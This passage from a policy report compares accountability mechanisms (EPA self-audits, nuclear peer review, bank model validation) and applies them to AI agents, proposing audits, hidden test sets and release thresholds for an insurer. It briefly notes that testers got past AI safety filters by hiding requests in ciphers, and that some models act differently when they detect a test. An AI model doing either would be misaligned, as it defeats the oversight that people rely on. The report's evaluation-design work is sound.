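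The successful companies also involved more people. Thirteen of 44 interviewees at SouthMining and WaterCo described lower-level managers as critical to carrying out the programmes, compared with one of 36 at the other two companies. Both studies also found good results from cross-departmental groups. A company could still make one named person responsible for the result and let local managers choose how to achieve it.

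The study covered only four companies, one of which sells tobacco, so its findings cannot establish a general rule. The researchers also knew which companies had done well when they looked for reasons. Success may have produced some of the differences they found, since local managers are more enthusiastic about a programme that visibly works. The researchers also acknowledge that outsiders find it harder to evaluate a company that does something different in every location. A regulator who wants to compare sites may therefore press companies towards the uniform approach, which worked less well in this study. Measuring the same outcome everywhere and letting each site choose its method would ease that conflict.

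### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an audit policy in 1995. The agency waives much or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company looks for its own violations, reports them promptly, corrects them and takes steps to prevent them from happening again. A company's promise to take those preventive steps could be sincere, or it could be made only to reduce the fine.

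Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to study when companies kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

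These results are compatible. A plant manager who expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep the equipment in order. If she signs a commitment only because the regulator has threatened her company, signing may be enough to end the threat, and she may then lose interest. Short and Toffel give a more psychological explanation, in which enforcement can support or undermine an organisation's sense that it ought to obey the law.

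Selection might explain part of the pattern, because companies that volunteer before anyone threatens them may already be better run. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor past records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so the policy worked worst for the companies that most needed to change. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

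Kalev and colleagues offer another comparison between a legal duty and its enforcement. Employers that signed a federal contract were legally required to pursue affirmative action, but signing did not by itself increase the share of women or black people among their managers. Compliance reviews were followed by an increase, as Kalev and Dobbin also found, but only 32% of the contractors in this study had ever been reviewed.

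### Peer review in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry built a system that uses pressure from insurers, competitors and the government. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies that ran other reactors feared that one more accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, and later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO worked in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

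About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and discusses any problems with the company's chief executive. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Because the reviewers run reactors themselves, they are harder to impress with paperwork than auditors who have never worked in a control room.

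A poor grade from INPO costs the company money because the operators' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires operators to belong to INPO. A poor grade embarrasses the chief executive too, because INPO has shown the industry's chief executives one another's grades at a private annual meeting, with the companies named. INPO does not publish the grades, on the theory that staff will speak more openly to reviewers if their answers won't be made public.

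The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needed help from the government. INPO criticised the plant's management for years and got little response. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a harshly critical assessment, and the company's two most senior executives left within months. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable regulator backing it in its first decade.

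American reactors became much more reliable under this system. Around 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Reactors produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. There has been no second meltdown at an American power plant. About 100 reactors running for 40 years without a meltdown, or 4,000 reactor-years, gives a 95% upper bound on the meltdown rate of roughly one per 1,300 reactor-years.

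It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The federal regulator tightened its own rules after the accident, staff gained experience, and electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. The system also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had continued for years despite repeated visits by INPO and the government.

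The evidence for INPO consists of a plausible mechanism, a well-documented history and a large improvement. It is weaker than Johnson's evidence on press releases. INPO may also be hard to copy in other industries, because American nuclear operators were few, mostly sold electricity in separate regions and knew that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident.

### What each approach needs

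| | Publication | Named owner | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | An outcome that outsiders can count | A person or group with authority over the work | A sanction that the organisation expects to face |
| Who must act on bad news | Workers, customers or competitors | The owner | A regulator, insurer or court |
| Likely failure | The organisation improves only the score | The owner can report a problem but not fix it | The organisation does just enough to end the threat |
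| Best evidence here | Similar fines with and without publicity | 708 workplaces over three decades | Clean Air Act records and federal reviews of employers |

Publishing outcomes requires the most accurate measurement, because a bad figure can mislead thousands of people who have no way to check it. A named owner can manage with rougher information, since she can visit the site and ask questions. A regulator can act on even less, such as one serious violation, but needs the will and the resources to penalise it. The extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little because severe penalties rarely followed.

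Kalev and colleagues found that diversity training, ratings, networks and mentoring each worked better for at least one group when someone was also responsible for increasing diversity. Mentoring was followed by a rise of about 35% in black women's odds of being managers at workplaces with a diversity plan, committee or staff, and by no clear change elsewhere. Adding more programmes did less. For black men, having three or more programmes made no significant difference compared with having none, so the choice of programme mattered more than the number.

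The same study also examined how employers' programmes fared under legal pressure. Training for managers was followed by a rise of about 11% in the odds for white women at federal contractors, but a fall of about 9% at other employers. Kalev and colleagues think this is because contractors usually put someone in charge of compliance, but managers may also take training more seriously when the government might review the results. The data can't separate these explanations.

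Johnson's results show that the effect of publicity depended on who could respond to it, though unions are only one such group. Short and Toffel found that surveillance helped organisations keep their promises, but threats did not. The nuclear industry was subject to a combination of peer review, financial penalties, personal embarrassment and a regulator that could close a plant. Because these measures began almost everywhere at once, nobody can tell which were necessary.

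None of these studies varied publication, ownership and enforcement independently. A regulator with 800 similar sites could do so by deciding at random, separately for each site and each measure, whether to publish the site's results, require a named manager with the power to stop work, and guarantee a follow-up inspection with fines. Each of the eight combinations would have only about 100 sites, but the regulator could still test each measure by comparing about 400 sites that had it with about 400 that didn't.

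## Carrying these remedies over to AI deployment

Inspections and checklists worked best when the testers were independent of the people they tested and when a bad result could stop the work. Banks have applied both ideas to their statistical models since 2011. Newer arrangements for language models and agents mostly apply them only in part, and there is little evidence yet of what these arrangements achieve.

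### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on these models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), applies essentially the same text to the banks the FDIC supervises.

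The regulators built the guidance around *effective challenge*, critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The people who validate a model should have no stake in whether it passes, enough expertise to find its faults, and explicit authority to challenge its developers. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should tightly limit its use, until the faults are fixed. The bank should review every model at least once a year, including those it buys from vendors.

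Validators should also compare a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it, and study how often staff override the model, because frequent overrides often mean that it needs rebuilding. The regulators suggested judging validators' influence partly by past cases in which their work had changed a model, so a validation department that kept perfect files but had never changed anything would do badly on that measure.

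The validators still work for the bank, which can weaken their reviews. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring one trading portfolio's risk, which halved the reported figure. The bank's own investigation later found that staff ran the model by copying numbers between spreadsheets and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found signs that the trading unit had pressured the reviewers into hurrying. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

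Evidence from Europe indicates that outside re-checking changes banks' models. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and a lower figure lets them hold less capital. The ECB (2021), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported on 200 on-site investigations of these models at 65 banks. Its inspectors made more than 5,000 findings and set binding deadlines for corrections. Risk-weighted assets for the models concerned rose by €275 billion, or 12%. At a basic capital requirement of 8%, that would mean about €22 billion more capital.

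These banks had their own validators, and supervisors had to approve each model before its first use, so the faults had survived at least two earlier checks. Part of the increase may reflect stricter or more uniform interpretation of the rules rather than errors. The ECB's figures show that inspectors with legal powers changed numbers that the banks had a financial reason to keep low, but not whether fewer banks will fail. In the United States, practitioners writing for the risk managers' association GARP (2022) argue that banks worldwide had failed for a decade to deliver the core ideas of model risk management, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement.

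### What US bank regulators now ask about generative AI

In April 2026 the three American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but gives banks more discretion.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every model, at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Only with the gap documented and other controls in place | Acceptable in some cases, such as urgent business need, with suitable controls |
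| Serious faults | Restrict the model until someone fixes it, or reject it | Consider adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific mention | Excluded |

Supervisors will not criticise banks simply for ignoring the new guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The 2011 text was also formally only guidance, but GARP's paper describes it as a regulation that all banks had to comply with. The change may therefore weaken validators inside banks, who can no longer tell reluctant colleagues that the examiners will insist.

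The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance because it is new and changes quickly. They expect banks to apply their general risk controls to it instead. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must sort out many of the problems with AI agents on their own.

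Regulators soon began to fill the gap. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that they had started asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a term that a recent executive order applies to AI in general.

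The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than at how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that drafts internal memos. The framework covers testing, independent challenge and human supervisors who can intervene in practice. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no enforceable standards. Most of its components list things a bank "may" do.

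Much will depend on what evidence examiners accept. Any bank can produce a testing policy if asked for one. It would be much harder to satisfy examiners with paperwork if they asked how many versions of an agent the bank's validators blocked last year, and then regraded twenty of the agent's answers.

### Outside testing and graded audits

Some developers let outsiders test their most capable models and the safeguards around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of safety filters. The testers found ways around them, including hiding requests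 in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

These tests were substantive, because they could find faults and the findings led to changes. But they lacked other features of the Gujarat audits, in which plants could not choose their auditor and other experts repeated some of the measurements. AI developers generally decide which evaluators to admit, for how long and to which systems. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise outside evaluation of their riskiest models, but the exceptions include cases where they cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to use any.

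Readers of a short audit summary also can't easily tell how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) addresses this by proposing four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would let a regulator demand more scrutiny where the danger is greater.

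An assurance level could also mislead, because it describes the strength of the evidence and not the quality of the system. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a model is unsafe. If companies advertised only the level, customers might read it as a safety grade, much as some buyers read an environmental management certificate as proof of low pollution. Publishing the auditor's main findings next to the level would reduce that risk.

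Even an excellent audit of a developer helps the insurer in this report's example only a little. Frontier audits focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over the model. They don't cover whether an agent built on that model interprets the insurer's flood exclusion correctly.

### Incident reports

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers extreme events, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident they find to the provider and the authorities.

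A legal deadline and a fine give companies a reason to report what they know, but someone has to recognise the incident first, and hospital staff often don't. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' internal reporting systems and estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not recognised the event as something to report.

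False insurance advice is harder to recognise than a fall from a hospital bed. If 1,000 customers a month get a wrong answer and one in a hundred complains, the insurer records ten incidents. A drop to five could mean that the agent has improved or that customers have given up complaining. Incident reports are most useful for learning why a known failure happened, while checking a random sample of answers is a much better way to count failures.

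California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what developers should disclose about those uses. They suggest that companies report how independently the models work, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. The last item would be the most informative, provided the company also had to report which attempts succeeded. Under their proposal, companies would share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders, so the public would still depend on those recipients to act.

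### Insurance that depends on test results

An insurer that covers a deployer against its AI agent's mistakes has a financial reason to find out how often the agent makes them. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in coverage. The percentage exaggerates the scale of the increase, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

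Specialists have started to sell separate cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Such a policy requires someone to measure the system's error rate at the start and again after a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines a standard for AI agents with audits, tests and insurance.

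A deployer can choose its underwriter, as plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors, so lenient underwriters may attract more business. But a lenient underwriter eventually pays for the accidents it failed to foresee, while a lenient auditor usually doesn't. This makes insurance more promising than ordinary certification, at least for harms that lead to claims. If the agent wrongly tells a customer she isn't covered and she never finds out, she won't sue, so the underwriter has no financial reason to look for that error.

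There is no good evidence yet that AI insurance makes agents safer. American reactor operators improved while their insurer used safety grades to set premiums, but other pressures on them grew at the same time. AI underwriters also lack the long claims records that insurers use to price house fire insurance, so their early discounts may reward whatever is easy to verify, such as a written safety policy.

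| Arrangement | Testers independent of the builders? | What do they measure? | Can a bad result stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank validation under the 2011 guidance | Separate staff of the same bank, plus examiners | Forecasts against real outcomes | Yes |
| OCC framework for generative AI | Left to the bank, subject to examination | Left to the bank | Left to the bank, unless its practice is unsafe or illegal |
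| Outside tests of frontier models | Yes, though the developer usually admits them | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Usually the developer decides |
| Incident reporting | No, the company reports on itself | Serious events that somebody notices | Not by itself |
| Insurance based on tests | Yes, though the deployer chooses the underwriter | Errors likely to cause claims | It can raise the price or end the cover |

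### Why US hospitals tested more of their models

Hospitals are a rare example of a large sector where AI evaluation has become more thorough. Among US hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, and the share that had tested them for bias rose by 13. Nobody has established the cause, but the timing and the details of the survey make some explanations more likely than others.

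In December 2023 the health department finalised HTI-1, a federal transparency rule that required suppliers of certified health records software to describe the predictive models they provide, including how they had tested them. The rule cannot have compelled any of the testing in the 2024 survey, because the survey ended in September and the duty did not begin until 1 January 2025. The rule also applied to software suppliers rather than hospitals.

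The rule may still have had an effect in advance, because suppliers had to prepare their descriptions during 2024 and hospitals knew more information was coming. Deng and colleagues similarly write that regulators can use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to make companies build up their responsible AI work.

A second rule, published in May 2024, applied directly to hospitals. It gave those receiving federal money a year to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that might discriminate and to reduce that risk. The larger rise in bias testing is consistent with this rule, but bias testing also started from a lower level and so had more room to grow.

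The hospitals' mix of models changed too. The share of hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%. A hospital soon learns whether a patient missed an appointment or an insurer paid a bill, so these models are easier to check than one that predicts a patient's decline. A hospital that added three billing models and tested them all could move from testing "some" of its models to testing "most" without testing any more of its clinical models.

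A change in which hospitals use AI is a less likely explanation, although hospitals in larger systems test more than independent ones (76% against 41% for accuracy). For a change in mix alone to raise the average by 8 points, the systems' share of users would have had to grow by about 23 points (8/0.35) in one year. About nine in ten users in the 2024 survey belonged to a system, and AI use had grown by similar amounts in both groups. But a few large systems may have changed their policy for dozens of hospitals at once, in which case the rise reflects fewer separate decisions than there are hospitals.

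Staff concerns can also start the process. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes how a small rural hospital in Vermont set up an AI committee after doctors asked in 2025 whether patients should consent to software that listens to their appointments. The committee requires a named owner for each tool, performance measures, a yearly re-evaluation and a review after major upgrades. However, the owner reports on the tool's results, and the committee gets much of its information about testing from a vendor questionnaire. Dale co-chairs the committee, Batchelder's consultancy sponsored the article, and the article gives no figures on errors or patients.

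Federal support for this kind of checking may not last. In December 2025 the health department proposed to stop requiring suppliers to describe their models. If the proposal becomes final, hospitals will have to demand the descriptions in their contracts, which a large hospital system can do much more easily than a rural hospital with one supplier.

### What transfers badly

A deployer usually cannot look inside the model it rents the way an engineer in Bangladesh could look at a factory's columns. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but it still expects banks to compare a bought model's outputs with real outcomes. This comparison works well for common errors, since the insurer can count false answers about burst pipes without knowing how the model produced them. It is much less useful for rare failures, because a fault that affects one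 answer in a million probably won't appear in a sample of a few hundred. For those, the deployer depends on what the developer and outside auditors disclose.

AI systems also change faster than most things that inspectors certify. If the insurer's model changes every three months, an annual audit covers the version in use for at most three months of the year. The insurer can control some changes by asking its vendor for a fixed version and repeating its tests before it accepts a new one. But the Vermont hospital found that AI can arrive in an upgrade to software it already owns, so a deployer that checks only new purchases will miss some systems.

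The historical programmes could also use records that someone else kept, such as death registers, compensation claims and yearly staff counts. No comparable register exists for people who received bad advice from an AI agent. A deployer has to create the outcome data itself, which lets it decide what counts as an error. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results before release may not carry over to live use.

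### A programme for the insurer

The following programme would show the insurer how many of its agent's answers are right and give someone the power to act on the result. Nobody has tested this combination on AI agents, and controlled experiments on any responsible AI practice are scarce, so the case for each part is based on what worked elsewhere.

| Work | Assumption | Specialist hours a year |
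|---|---|---|
| Marking live answers | 500 a month, 15 minutes each | 1,500 |
| Outside re-marking | 10% of those answers | 150 |
| Hidden test | 600 cases for each of four releases, 5 minutes each | 200 |
| New test cases | 600 a year, 30 minutes each | 300 |

The total of 2,150 hours is a little more than one full-time post. Having a specialist approve every answer about an exclusion would take about thirteen posts.

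Each month, software draws a random sample of 400 answers from all of that month's traffic, and the product team can't remove any. If 2% of questions concern floods, the sample will include only about eight flood answers, so the insurer draws another 100 and reports them separately. Claims specialists outside the product team write down their own view of each question before they see the agent's reply, then mark the reply against the policy wording.

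An outside expert then re-marks 50 answers without seeing the first verdict. This copies the back-checks in Gujarat, which were part of a reform that sharply reduced false reports. Staff in Copenhagen's operating theatres ticked off checks they hadn't performed, which is another reason to look at the work itself.

Checking the sample would become symbolic if tired specialists approved everything, or if the product team persuaded them to count misleading answers as "partly right". Planting a few known wrong answers each month would reveal whether specialists were approving everything, and the outside expert should notice if they were marking too leniently. Even with honest marking, a rise in errors would take time to confirm. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in 400 answers would rise from 8 to 16. Chance alone could produce that increase, so the insurer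 might need two months to be sure the rate had changed.

**A hidden test set.** Before each release, the agent answers 600 questions that its engineers have never seen. Claims specialists write the questions from recent cases, keep the mix of easy and hard ones close to that in live use, and replace a quarter of them each time. European carmakers knew their test in advance, and cars that passed it polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

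The questions won't stay hidden forever. The vendor may keep copies of what passes through its model, and engineers will learn something from every failure that specialists explain to them. Banks compare their forecasts with outcomes, and the insurer can do the same with its test results. If the agent gets 0.5% of the hidden test wrong but 4% of live answers, the test is too easy or has leaked, and the insurer should rewrite it.

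**A release threshold.** Before the test, the insurer decides that it will release a version only if that version gets no more than six of the 600 questions wrong.

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 4% |

The threshold blocks most bad versions, but it also blocks four in ten versions with an error rate of 1%. The insurer could reduce these false alarms by testing more cases. Setting the consequence in advance matters because accurate audits in Gujarat had the most effect where a penalty was likely.

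A manager can undermine the threshold by raising it after a failure or by submitting new versions until one passes. If engineers submit 20 slightly different versions, each with a true error rate of 2% and therefore a 4.4% chance of passing, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.956²⁰), assuming each faces new questions. The insurer should therefore record every attempt and require a version that follows several failures to pass a second, larger test.

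**A named person should be able to stop the release.** The head of claims is a sensible choice, because her department deals with customers who have received false advice. She can also send live questions back to human staff, and her bonus should not depend on the launch date. The nurses who enforced the catheter checklist at Johns Hopkins had similar authority. American employers made more progress on diversity with someone in charge of it than with training.

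She may have no real authority if the chief executive overrules her whenever a launch is urgent. Counting how often she has stopped a release is a useful check, but not over short periods, when there may be no faulty version to stop. If one version in ten is faulty, the chance that all four of a year's releases are sound is 66% (0.9⁴). The internal auditors could secretly submit a deliberately faulty version once a year to see whether it gets through. Any decision to overrule her should go to the board in writing, with the test result attached.

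**Published error rates.** Every quarter the insurer publishes how many answers were marked, how many were wrong, the separate result for floods, and the share of questions the agent refused or passed to staff. With the last figure, readers could tell if the agent had improved its score by refusing hard questions. OSHA's press releases worked best where strong unions could respond, so the insurer should send the figures to groups with similar influence, such as corporate clients and consumer groups.

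Publishing error rates puts the first company to do it at a disadvantage. An insurer that admits to 2% wrong answers may look worse than a rival that has never counted, and customers' lawyers will read the figures too. The insurer might then narrow its definition of "wrong" until the rate looked harmless, just as hospitals could choose which checklist figure to report. Sharing the results with clients under contract would be an easier first step. A regulator could remove the disadvantage by requiring every insurer to publish its error rate, use the same definition of an error, and have outside experts re-mark a sample.
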